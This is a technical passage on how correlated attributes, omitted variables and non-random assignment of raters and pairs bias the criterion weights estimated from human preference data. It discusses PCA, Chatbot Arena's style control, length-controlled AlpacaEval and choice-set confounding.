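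### Uncorrelated directions are not criteria

Principal component analysis replaces correlated attributes with uncorrelated variables called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original attributes. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most in the data, and each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

When two standardised attributes such as accuracy and length are positively correlated, their principal components are always their sum and their difference. These don't depend on what the raters want, because the procedure uses only the attributes. A regression on the components gives two uncorrelated weights, but "accurate and long" is not a criterion that anyone applies. Converting the weights back to accuracy and length returns the same imprecise estimates the analyst started with.

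Analysts often drop principal components that vary little. When accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9, their sum accounts for 95% of the variation, so analysts may drop their difference. Doing so forces the two weights to be equal and discards the only information about how the total weight is divided between them.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to embeddings instead of named attributes. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen response's, then extracted the principal components of the differences. They tested each of the top 100 components as a separate preference model on comparisons involving a known criterion. With embeddings from a small Gemma model, the same component scored best for humor (96.4%) and tied for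 best for user-friendliness (79.8%). Another component was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

A conventional preference model scored only 69.0% on humor and 50.6% on user-friendliness, so the components clearly contain useful information. Taking the best of 100 on test sets that may have had little more than 80 examples inflates the results, but luck would not produce 96.4%. Luo and colleagues describe the components as interpretable, but a direction that predicts both humor and user-friendliness does not separate the two, which is a problem for anyone estimating criterion weights. They also note that the sign of a component is arbitrary, so the analysis alone cannot show whether people prefer more or less of what the component measures.

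### When the correlation reverses

A wrong estimate of the split may do no harm until the model is applied to data in which accurate responses are short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this situation experimentally. They set the reward of each UltraFeedback response to ¼ of its truthfulness grade plus ¾ of its instruction-following grade, and labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred. From these comparisons they drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the differences in the two grades. They trained the preference models on text embeddings and preference labels, without the grades.

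Each model was tested on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, so that the two attributes had a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
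| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points as the correlation rose, and would miss a fall of 6.7 points on the reversed data. The correlation in UltraFeedback itself is 0.63, close to the 0.6 row, so the problem doesn't require an unusual dataset.

The experiment measures accuracy, not weights, so it provides limited evidence about regressions on labelled attributes. These models had to infer truthfulness and instruction-following from the embeddings, and some of the loss in accuracy may come from failing to distinguish the two. Pairs with conflicting grades are also harder in general, because the two contributions to the reward partly cancel. This probably explains much of the 4.8-point gap that exists even without correlation in training.

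### Why good prediction does not validate the weights

When attributes are correlated, very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. Analysts often support their weights by showing that the regression predicts new choices well, but in this case that is only weak evidence that the weights are correct.

If response A is both more truthful than response B and better at following instructions, any two positive weights predict that A wins. Only pairs in which the attributes conflict can therefore distinguish one set of positive weights from another. For normally distributed differences, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of conflicting pairs as ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the differences in the two attributes. The share is 50% when ρ is 0 and 14% when ρ is 0.9.

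Suppose the true weights are ¼ and ¾, as in their experiment, and raters make no errors. One analyst believes that the weights are equal, and another has them the wrong way round, at ¾ and ¼. The same normal model gives the share of choices that each would predict correctly:

| Correlation | Conflicting pairs | Equal weights correct | Swapped weights correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 85% | 70% |
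| 0.63 | 28% | 93% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 96% | 93% |

When two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, an analyst who swaps their weights, and so has their order of importance backwards, would still predict 93% of choices correctly. On just the pairs where the two attributes favor different options, the swapped weights would be right only 49% of the time.

Inconsistency among real raters makes rival sets of weights even harder to tell apart by predictive accuracy. The pairs on which the weights disagree tend to be ones where the attributes nearly cancel, so raters are close to indifferent and no set of weights can predict their choices well. The 71.3% accuracy of the sycophancy regression shows that its attributes together matter to raters, but it provides little evidence about whether truthfulness deserves more weight than a closely correlated attribute. This insensitivity to the exact weights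 also helps explain how Go and colleagues could select good responses with two quite different sets of weights.

A fairer test would score the regression only on conflicting pairs, and compare it there with rival weights such as equal ones.

### More comparisons

If the correlation between attributes is imperfect, an analyst can still estimate their weights precisely by collecting more data. Reaching the precision that uncorrelated attributes would give takes 5.3 times as many comparisons at a correlation of 0.9, and about 50 times as many at 0.99.

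When two attributes are correlated, even a very large sample relies on the few pairs that break the pattern to separate their weights, and those pairs may be unusual in other ways. If long but inaccurate responses come mostly from one model that rambles, the data separate accuracy from length mostly through that model's responses. The software will report a narrow interval, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the regression accounts for whatever else is unusual about those responses.

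### Sampling pairs in which the attributes conflict

Choosing informative pairs before anyone rates them is more efficient. An analyst with a large pool of unrated pairs can label their attributes first, then send raters a sample with extra pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a 61-word summary of a Reddit post covers 44% of the post's facts, while a 93-word summary covers 39%. Annotators preferred the shorter summary. One such choice isn't evidence of a general preference, but many could show whether people like length or the coverage that usually accompanies it.

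Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, worked out how much a conflicting pair is worth in a simple case. Half of a simulated population always picks the more helpful response, and the other half always picks the more honest one. An observer sees one choice and has to guess which kind of person made it. If the pair conflicts, the choice gives the answer away. If the same response is both more helpful and more honest, everyone picks it, and the observer can only toss a coin. The best possible error rate is therefore half the share of pairs without conflict, or

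¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

for normally distributed scores. The error is 25% when helpfulness and honesty are uncorrelated, 36% at a correlation of 0.63 and 43% at 0.9. Further choices help slowly if they come from the same source. To get the error below 5%, the observer needs 4 random pairs without correlation but 15 at a correlation of 0.9. With only conflicting pairs, a single choice is enough.

Kobalczyk and colleagues then trained models to infer a person's type from example choices. On the simulated data, the models came close to the theoretical error rate, but they did worse when helpfulness and honesty were more strongly correlated in training. On UltraFeedback, with people simulated from its helpfulness and honesty grades, the models were less accurate when fewer of the example pairs conflicted. A model trained on data with 50% conflicting pairs did clearly worse than models trained with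 75% or 100%.

Those results favour using only conflicting pairs because the task was to choose between two known types of people who never made mistakes. Estimating two weights is different because a sample of only conflicting pairs has a strong negative correlation, which increases the variance as much as a positive one of the same size. A correlation of either −0.8 or 0.8 would multiply the variance by 2.8. With the negative correlation, the difference between the weights would be precise and their sum imprecise. An analyst who wants both weights should mix conflicting and agreeing pairs until the correlation is near zero.

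In strongly correlated data, most conflicting pairs conflict only slightly, with one response a little shorter and a little more accurate than the other. These pairs provide little information about either weight, and an error in the accuracy label can easily create the apparent conflict. Pairs with large differences in opposite directions are more useful. If the pool has too few of them, someone has to write or generate suitable responses, and randomising their attributes would remove the correlation by design.

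### Asking raters for reasons

A rater who picks the longer and more accurate response could also say why. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting short explanations along with choices, as a clue to which attributes matter. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, ReCouPLe, on simulated robots.

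In one study's main test, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube always had the same color, so size and color explained the choices equally well. In the picking task, that color was red. A standard preference model correctly predicted 98% of new choices in that task when the colors stayed the same, but only 54% when the researchers swapped them. In a version that used camera images, accuracy after the swap was 17%, far below chance, because the model had evidently learned to prefer red. Something in how the network learns, rather than the data, favored color, much as a ridge penalty favors an equal split of weight between correlated attributes.

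ReCouPLe adds a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector. The method then splits the representation of each robot movement into a part along this vector and a remainder. Training encourages the model to account for the choice using the part that matches the reason. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the remainders of the two options.

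With two tasks in training, the stricter version raised accuracy on the color-swapped picking task to 82%. A simpler method that used the same reasons reached 62%, so accuracy also depends on how a method uses the reasons. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91%, while the other methods gained little. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. In a test with four tasks, however, it was less accurate on one of them than a model that used no reasons.

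The reasons in these experiments were synthetic and, in the cube tasks, always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable or costly to collect. A rater can also respond to length without knowing it, as in the painkiller example. Her stated reasons would include only what she consciously considers important, so weights estimated using them would contain the same mistake.

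People also tend to name one reason when several contributed. For the rater discussed earlier, an accuracy point adds 0.9 and the accompanying 100 words add 0.4. If asked why she chose the longer response, she might truthfully say that it was more accurate. The stricter version of ReCouPLe would then push the model toward attributing the whole 1.3 to accuracy. The looser version requires only that the stated reason contribute more than everything else, which is true for this rater, but it does not determine the exact split.

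## Omitted attributes

A regression can adjust only for recorded attributes. If accuracy and length are both in the regression, their correlation makes the weights imprecise. Leaving out accuracy biases the weight on length, which then includes part of the effect of accuracy because the two are correlated.

The size of the bias follows from a short derivation. Suppose the outcome y depends on the difference in length, L, and the difference in accuracy, A:

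y = w₁L + w₂A + noise

Accuracy consists of a part that length predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with length, so A = δL + remainder. The slope δ is what a regression of accuracy on length would give. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (w₁ + w₂δ)L + (w₂ × remainder + noise)

No term in the second bracket is correlated with L, so a regression on length alone estimates w₁ + w₂δ, the true weight on length plus the weight on accuracy times the slope of accuracy on length. The extra term, w₂δ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if raters don't care about accuracy (w₂ = 0) or if accuracy is unrelated to length (δ = 0).

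The bias can reverse the sign of an estimated weight. Suppose length has a true weight of −0.2 and accuracy has a true weight of 0.8. If both attributes have a standard deviation of 1, the slope from regressing accuracy on length equals their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, regressing preference on length alone gives length a weight of −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2, so the analyst would report that raters like length when they dislike it. With these true weights, any correlation above 0.25 makes the estimate positive.

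More data does not remove this bias, because δ, the slope relating accuracy to length in the responses, stays the same as the sample grows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval from 25 comparisons is about −0.3 to 0.7, which includes the true weight. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval is 0.18 to 0.22, which excludes it. The +0.2 is a good estimate of the predictive association between length and choice, but a poor estimate of the direct effect of length.

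The formula is only approximate for logistic regression. The same numbers would give about +0.19, because leaving out an attribute that matters also slightly shrinks the remaining weights.

### Adding attributes one at a time

Adding an omitted attribute brings the estimate closer to the truth if it is the only one missing. When two are missing, their biases may partly cancel, so adding only one can make the estimate worse by removing that cancellation.

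Suppose raters also dislike repetition, with a weight of −0.6, and longer responses are more repetitive, again with a correlation of 0.5. Among responses of equal length, accuracy and repetition are unrelated.

| Attributes in the regression | Estimated weight on length |
|---|---|
| Length | −0.1 |
| Length, repetition | +0.2 |
| Length, accuracy | −0.5 |
| Length, accuracy, repetition | −0.2 (true weight) |

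The shortest regression happens to come closest to the truth. Adding repetition alone gives the wrong sign, and adding accuracy alone makes the dislike of length look more than twice as strong as it is. An analyst who saw only two or three of these rows could not tell which was best.

Lin and colleagues found a hint of this pattern in a test on Amazon reviews. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten word categories, such as internet slang, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated one category's effect while adjusting for two of the others, then three, and so on up to all nine. Between two and about five categories, the estimates drifted slightly away from the truth, though within the margin of error. The estimates approached the truth only when more categories were added.

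A weight that barely changes as attributes are added is only weak evidence that omitted attributes cause little bias. If nobody has measured accuracy and the added attributes are only weakly related to it, adding them does little to remove the bias from omitting accuracy.

### Style control

The best-known adjustment of this kind is on Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The aim there is to estimate how strong each model is, and the worry is that a model may win votes through long, heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the leaderboard's Bradley–Terry regression. (The post first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).) The model is

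P(left answer wins) = σ( β_left − β_right + Σₛ γₛzₛ )

Each β is a model's strength, zₛ is the difference between the two answers on style feature s, and γₛ is the weight on that feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore scores 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

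When the regression included style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Among the style features, length had by far the largest weight.

Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with quality. They give the example of a question that needs reasoning, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression behind the ranking includes a separate strength for each model, so the weight on length depends on whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long for that matchup. If those answers are also unusually accurate, the omitted-variable formula implies that the estimated weight on length includes some of the weight on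 accuracy.

If the figures from the sign-reversal example hold within matchups, the regression gives length a weight of +0.2 when the true weight is −0.2. For a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's, style control then subtracts 0.2 from its relative strength when it should add 0.2. On the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, this error puts the model with longer answers at a disadvantage of about 70 points. Style control can therefore overcorrect, and no one could detect the error from the votes.

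The four features also leave out most of what people mean by style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression with emoji count and five sentiment levels, from very negative to very positive. The same limitation applies because, as Arena notes, a positive tone may itself be correlated with answer quality.

Arena still uses style control. Its *FAQ* mentions style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, which can easily include extra features, and the code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* supports it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary regression by default in August 2025 because response style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A style weight estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

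In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias. It could do this because it records where each answer appeared and which company made the model, but it has no comparable record of each answer's accuracy.

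### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses a language model as the rater. An evaluated model and a baseline model each answer 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge favours long answers, so developers could raise their win rate by making their models wordier.

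Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For each evaluated model, they fitted a logistic regression of the form

P(model beats baseline) = σ( θ + φ tanh(d/s) + ψgₓ )

Here θ is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, d is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of d. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length counts for less. The last term accounts for gₓ, the difficulty of instruction x. After estimating the weights, the method sets d to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

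The adjustment mostly helped models with short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Snorkel's preference-tuned version of Mistral, which wrote longer answers than the baseline, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether developers could still game the score by asking a model to be concise or detailed. Depending on the instruction, the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across the models tested, the variation relative to each model's average fell from 25% to 10%. For some weaker models, the range changed little in percentage points, falling from 13.8 to 12.2 for the June 2023 GPT-4 and rising from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5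 Turbo. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that changing the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

Some of this remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that has to be concise may leave out useful content. The regression cannot separate the effect of missing content from a dislike of short answers, because length is the only answer attribute it includes.

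The main evidence for the method is that the adjusted ranking agrees better with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). This makes the adjusted score useful as a cheap substitute for human votes. It is weaker evidence that the score is free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena did not yet control for style, and length later turned out to be the dominant style factor in its votes.

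Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could also exploit the adjustment itself by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever the lengths match, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts many wins at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model before attributing them to length, reduced the gamed score to 12.2%. The penalty barely changed ordinary models' scores, but it is another convention for dividing credit between correlated causes.

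Controlling for length does not remove the judge's other biases. Mistral Large won 45.5% of its comparisons when it was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, although both judges ranked the five tested models in the same order. Newer models still show self-preference. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The AlpacaEval results are from 2024, and current models are much stronger than its baseline and judge, so its method is now more useful than its scores.

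### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Style control and AlpacaEval adjust for a few chosen features. Lin and colleagues try to adjust for everything in the text except the attribute they are studying. They call that attribute the focal language and the rest the non-focal language. The isolated causal effect is the difference the focal language makes when the non-focal language has the same distribution whether or not the focal language is present. For length, this means comparing long and short responses that are accurate, well structured and polite equally often.

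The estimator combines two models. One predicts the outcome from the focal attribute and a description of the rest of the text. The other uses the description to predict whether the focal attribute is present, and the estimator uses this prediction to give more weight to texts that are unusual for their description. If only 5% of responses with a certain description are long, each long one counts 20 times. The estimate is unbiased if either model is correct.

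Both models need a description of the non-focal language. No description is complete, and whatever it leaves out is a potential omitted attribute. Lin and colleagues measure a description's fidelity and overlap. Fidelity is how well the first model predicts the outcome, measured by its mean squared error σ². Overlap is the extent to which the data contain comparable texts with and without the focal attribute, measured by the mean squared weight ν². Smaller values of σ² and ν² are better.

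A richer description usually predicts the outcome better, but it may also predict the focal attribute so well that few or no comparable texts remain. Suppose half of all responses are long. If the description gives no information about length, ν² is 4. If it predicts length with 95% confidence, ν² is 21, and at 99% it is 101. At that point the estimate depends on a few unusual responses with very large weights.

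Lin and colleagues combine both measures in a limit on the bias:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y and C_D measure how much the missing parts of the description would add to the model of the outcome and to the weights, respectively. The robustness value is the size of the estimated effect divided by σν. Omitted-variable bias cannot reverse the sign of the estimate as long as C_Y × C_D stays below this value. If extra length raises the share of wins by 10 percentage points and σ is 0.45, the robustness value is 0.11 when the description does not help predict length, but 0.05 when it predicts length with 95% confidence. The richer description must reduce the missing information enough to offset this drop.

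In the Amazon test, when simulated votes depended linearly on the word categories, adding categories improved fidelity but worsened overlap, and on balance the robustness value rose. When the votes followed a more complicated pattern, the robustness value for internet slang held steady up to six categories and then dropped sharply. The estimate began to move away from the true effect at the same point, although its interval still contained the true effect. Six categories were probably better than nine in that case.

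The test on real outcomes was less conclusive. Lin and colleagues used about 5,000 Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide, to estimate the effect of the choice of drug on the chance of losing more than 5% of body weight. They represented the posts in many ways, from simple word lists to embeddings, and compared the estimates with the result of a clinical trial. The interval around every estimate included both the trial's result and zero.

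The experiment shows that the form of the description matters. The MPNet embedding had much worse overlap than any other description. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved overlap with little loss of fidelity, and moved the estimate from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. Compressing RoBERTa, another embedding, had the same effects. An analyst adjusting for response content in preference data may do better with a compact description than with the largest embedding available.

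### How strong would an omitted attribute have to be?

An analyst who can't measure an attribute can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues base their bound on recent work in sensitivity analysis, which builds on earlier studies including Cinelli and Hazlett's *Making Sense of Sensitivity*.

For a linear regression, the omitted-variable formula already gives a simple answer. An estimated weight of +0.2 on length would disappear if the regression had left out an attribute with a correlation of 0.5 with length and a weight of 0.4, or one with a correlation of 0.25 and a weight of 0.8. Shares of variation are easier to compare across attributes than weights are, and rewriting the bias w₂δ in terms of shares gives

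|bias| = (s / s_L) × √( R²_Y × R²_L / (1 − R²_L) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the regression's errors, and s_L is the standard deviation of the part of length that the other included attributes don't predict. The omitted attribute explains a share R²_L of the variation in that part of length and a share R²_Y of the variation in the regression's errors.

In the regression on length alone, s_L is 1 and s is 1.22, because the errors contain the noise and the part of accuracy that length doesn't predict. If an omitted attribute explained equal shares of the variation in length and the leftover variation in the outcome, each share would have to be 15% to produce a bias of 0.2 and bring the weight down to zero. Accuracy explains 25% of the first and 32% of the second, so it produces a bias of 0.4 and reverses the weight's sign.

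The analyst in this example doesn't know those last two numbers and has to judge whether 15% is plausible. A measured attribute can provide a benchmark. If readability were in the regression and explained 3% of each, an omitted attribute would need to be five times as strong as readability to cancel the weight on length. That would be reassuring if readability were one of the strongest influences on raters, but not if raters cared little about any of the measured attributes. Several weak omitted attributes can also add up to the effect of one strong one.

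For their benchmarks in the weight-loss study, Lin and colleagues removed word categories such as exercise and healing from the description of the posts, one at a time, and calculated how much explanatory power was lost each time. They then hid all mentions of the drug, of body weight and of gaining or losing in the posts themselves. Even an omission that serious would have left the lower limit on the estimated effect above zero. But this limit accounts only for bias from omission, and sampling error alone was enough to make the sign of the effect uncertain.

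The linear formula is harder to apply to a logistic regression of preferences. The analyst observes only whether each choice is A or B, not the errors in the index, and the model fixes the size of those errors by assumption. An omitted attribute therefore has no measured error variation to explain. Omitting attributes also rescales the logistic weights, so a 15% threshold from the linear formula is only a rough guide for a logistic model.

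One solution is to code the choices as 1 and 0 and fit a linear regression. The formula then holds exactly for the linear weights, although a straight line can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. The bound from Lin and colleagues also works for choices, because it applies to a difference in average outcomes rather than a logistic weight. An analyst who wants to keep the logistic regression can simulate the missing attribute with a chosen relationship to length and to the choices, then strengthen those relationships and refit the model until the weight on length reaches zero.

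## Confounding through prompts, raters and the choice of pairs

Even if a regression includes every attribute that matters to raters, its weights can misrepresent raters as a group, because nobody assigned the comparisons at random. Raters often write their own prompts, some kinds of pairs go mainly to some kinds of raters, and software decides which responses appear side by side. In each case, the people who judge a particular difference between responses may not be typical.

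This biases a weight only if raters differ in their weights. A rater's generosity to every response cancels, like the constants in the Bradley–Terry formula, but a taste for technical jargon still has an effect because it multiplies the difference in jargon between the two responses.

To see the effect on the estimate, let rater i have her own weight wᵢ on jargon, and let d be the difference in jargon. Her outcome is y = wᵢd + noise. With unlimited data, a linear regression that pools all raters and has no intercept estimates

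E[wᵢd²] / E[d²]

This is an average of the raters' weights in which a rater counts for more if her pairs differ more in jargon.

The medical experts described by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a good example. Suppose a fifth of raters are doctors, with a weight of 0.8 on jargon, and everyone else has a weight of −0.3. If all raters make equally many comparisons, the average weight is −0.08, a slight dislike. But doctors ask clinical questions, and some of the answers are full of jargon while others are plain, so d² averages 4 in their pairs. Other people's questions rarely produce jargon, so d² averages 0.25 in theirs. The regression returns

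(0.2 × 4 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.58

The analyst would report that raters like jargon, although four in five dislike it. If the data record which raters are doctors, the analyst can estimate a separate weight for each group by adding the product of "doctor" and the difference in jargon to the regression. Adding "doctor" as a column by itself would not work, because its value is the same for both items in a pair.

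### Raters who write their own prompts

Preference data often come from people who judge responses to their own prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, quotes Meta's account of collecting preferences for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two sampled responses, and those working on safety had separate instructions to focus on adversarial prompts. Similarly, for the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, workers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two, and the other counts as preferred. The rater's objective therefore influenced both the texts being compared and the choice between them.

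Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to test how much this matters when predicting the choices of helpfulness raters on prompts written to provoke harm, or of harmlessness raters on prompts that ask for help. The original data contain no such choices, so the experiment used an extended version from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations.

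In this experiment, ρ is the share of comparisons in which the rater's objective matches the prompt type. At 1.0, they always match, as in the original dataset. At 0.5, they are unrelated, as if prompts were assigned at random. For each of six values of ρ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew 30,000 training comparisons, half for each objective.

They trained three kinds of preference model on embeddings of the texts. Every model received the rater's objective but not the prompt type.

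The basic model feeds the embedding and the objective into one network, which returns a reward. The multihead model first condenses the text into a shared representation without using the objective, then passes it to one of two small networks, depending on the objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make this prediction fail, so that the model cannot rely on signs of the prompt type.

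| ρ in training | Basic, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When objective and prompt type were perfectly correlated, all three models' accuracy fell below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on matched cases rose slightly, so a developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would see no problem.

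Adversarial training helped most at intermediate values. At 0.8, the multihead model had lost 4.3 points relative to its accuracy at 0.5, and the adversarial model scored 2.7 points higher. At 1.0 the benefit disappeared. The training data then contain no examples of helpfulness raters judging provocative prompts, and changing the architecture cannot supply the missing evidence of what those raters would choose. The adversary also cannot distinguish a feature that only marks the prompt type from one that raters use. For example, whether a request is dangerous predicts the objective, but it also matters for judging which response is more harmless.

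The exact figures should be read with some caution because the mismatched labels are synthetic. Even at 0.5, the models did worse on mismatched cases than on matched ones, so confounding does not explain the whole gap. The experiment also made the task easier by giving the models the rater's objective, whereas public chatbot sites don't record whether a user wants help or wants to see what the model will refuse.

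The same problem affects weights estimated from HH-RLHF. Responses that engage with a violent or illegal request have a lower win rate in that dataset, but this probably depends heavily on workers who were asked to pick the more harmful response, which then counted as the loser. The lower win rate does not show what someone who wanted the information would have chosen.

### Different raters, different pairs

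A company can write all the prompts itself and still create the same confounding by sending medical questions to doctors and coding questions to programmers. Raters may also differ in how carefully they read. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers chatbot users who compare responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should favour the stronger model's response, while casual users may pick either with equal probability.

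A casual user of this kind has a weight of zero on every criterion. If casual users mostly see pairs that differ in length, and attentive users mostly see pairs that differ in accuracy, pooling their data shrinks the estimated weight on length far more than the estimated weight on accuracy. Accuracy then looks more important relative to length than it is to the attentive users.

*Users as Annotators* proposes inferring each user's attentiveness from past choices and keeping only the attentive users' labels. This could remove some of the distortion, but it is risky when estimating weights because the filter might discard a careful reader who often prefers the weaker model's shorter answers. Her record would look the same as that of someone choosing at random.

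Raters can also select themselves by skipping comparisons. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or lengthy examples. Those who do rate two very long answers may be unusually tolerant of length, and by the formula above their pairs count heavily if the two lengths differ a lot.

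### When the system chooses the pairs

Software usually selects the responses that a rater chooses between. Frauen and colleagues note that some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators. They also note that preference datasets compare only a small fraction of the possible model pairs, and that which pairs are compared depends on the policy in force at the time.

Economists and marketers face a similar problem when they study the choices of shoppers and commuters. They call the available options the choice set, which in AI preference data is usually the pair of responses. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) showed that observed choices can misrepresent the population's average preferences, but only when choice sets depend on the chooser and preferences also differ between choosers.

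In their example, people choose a pet. A quarter are cat people, who pick a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75% of the time. Nobody picks a fish. If everyone had the same options, 62.5% would pick a dog, whether or not a fish was available. But suppose three quarters of cat people are offered only a cat or a dog, while three quarters of dog people are offered a fish as well.

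The group not offered a fish is then half cat people, and 50% of it picks a dog. The group offered a fish is nine-tenths dog people, and 70% of it picks a dog. An analyst who did not know which people were cat people and which were dog people would conclude that offering a fish makes dogs more appealing. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even when every individual is consistent.

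An AI company could create the same illusion by testing a third response mainly on its expert users. Any preference specific to experts would then look like an effect of adding the third response.

### Weighting and regression

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two standard corrections. Inverse probability weighting makes each observation count in proportion to

1 / P(choice set | recorded characteristics of the chooser)

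so that combinations that were unlikely to occur count for more. In the pet example, a cat person offered two pets had a 3/4 chance of that offer and counts 4/3 times, while a dog person offered two pets had a 1/4 chance and counts 4 times. After weighting, the group without the fish has one cat person to every three dog people, as in the population, and 62.5% of it picks a dog.

The method relies on what Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set ignorability, which means that, given the recorded characteristics, the choice set does not depend on anything else about the chooser. The analyst must also estimate the probabilities correctly, and each must be above zero.

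The second correction is regression on the chooser's characteristics, so that the weights can vary from person to person, as in the example of separate weights for doctors. It requires preference ignorability, meaning that the recorded characteristics capture everything about the person that affects the choice. The regression formula must also be correct. Regression gives estimates for individuals, whereas weighting gives only the population average. An analyst can use both, and the guarantee of each still holds if its own conditions are met, but the estimates become noisier.

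Their test on Expedia hotel bookings supported the weighting correction. The data included facts about each search, such as the number of adults and children. These facts probably influenced which hotels Expedia displayed, but they cannot fully describe someone's taste in hotels. The correction moved the weight on price from strongly negative to much closer to zero in all four models they fitted.

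Tomlinson and colleagues explain that if a booking site already shows hotels that suit the user, the user can just pick the cheapest. People who insist on four stars may see only four-star hotels, so we can't tell from their choices how much they care about stars. Similarly, if a chatbot learned that a user wanted short answers and offered her only short ones, her choices would contain almost no information about her preference for short answers.

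The corrected hotel weights are plausible, but there are no observations of what people book from a random list to check them against. The list probabilities were also rough. There are far too many possible lists of hotels to estimate a separate probability for each, so Tomlinson and colleagues modelled only the average features of a list.

The commuting data illustrate the regression. In a San Francisco survey, 72% of people who could drive alone, share a car or take transit to work drove alone, compared with 83% of people who could also cycle. Earlier researchers had treated patterns like this as evidence that the available options change people's preferences. However, the people who prepared the data had worked out each respondent's options from personal details. For example, they included walking only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in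 the household.

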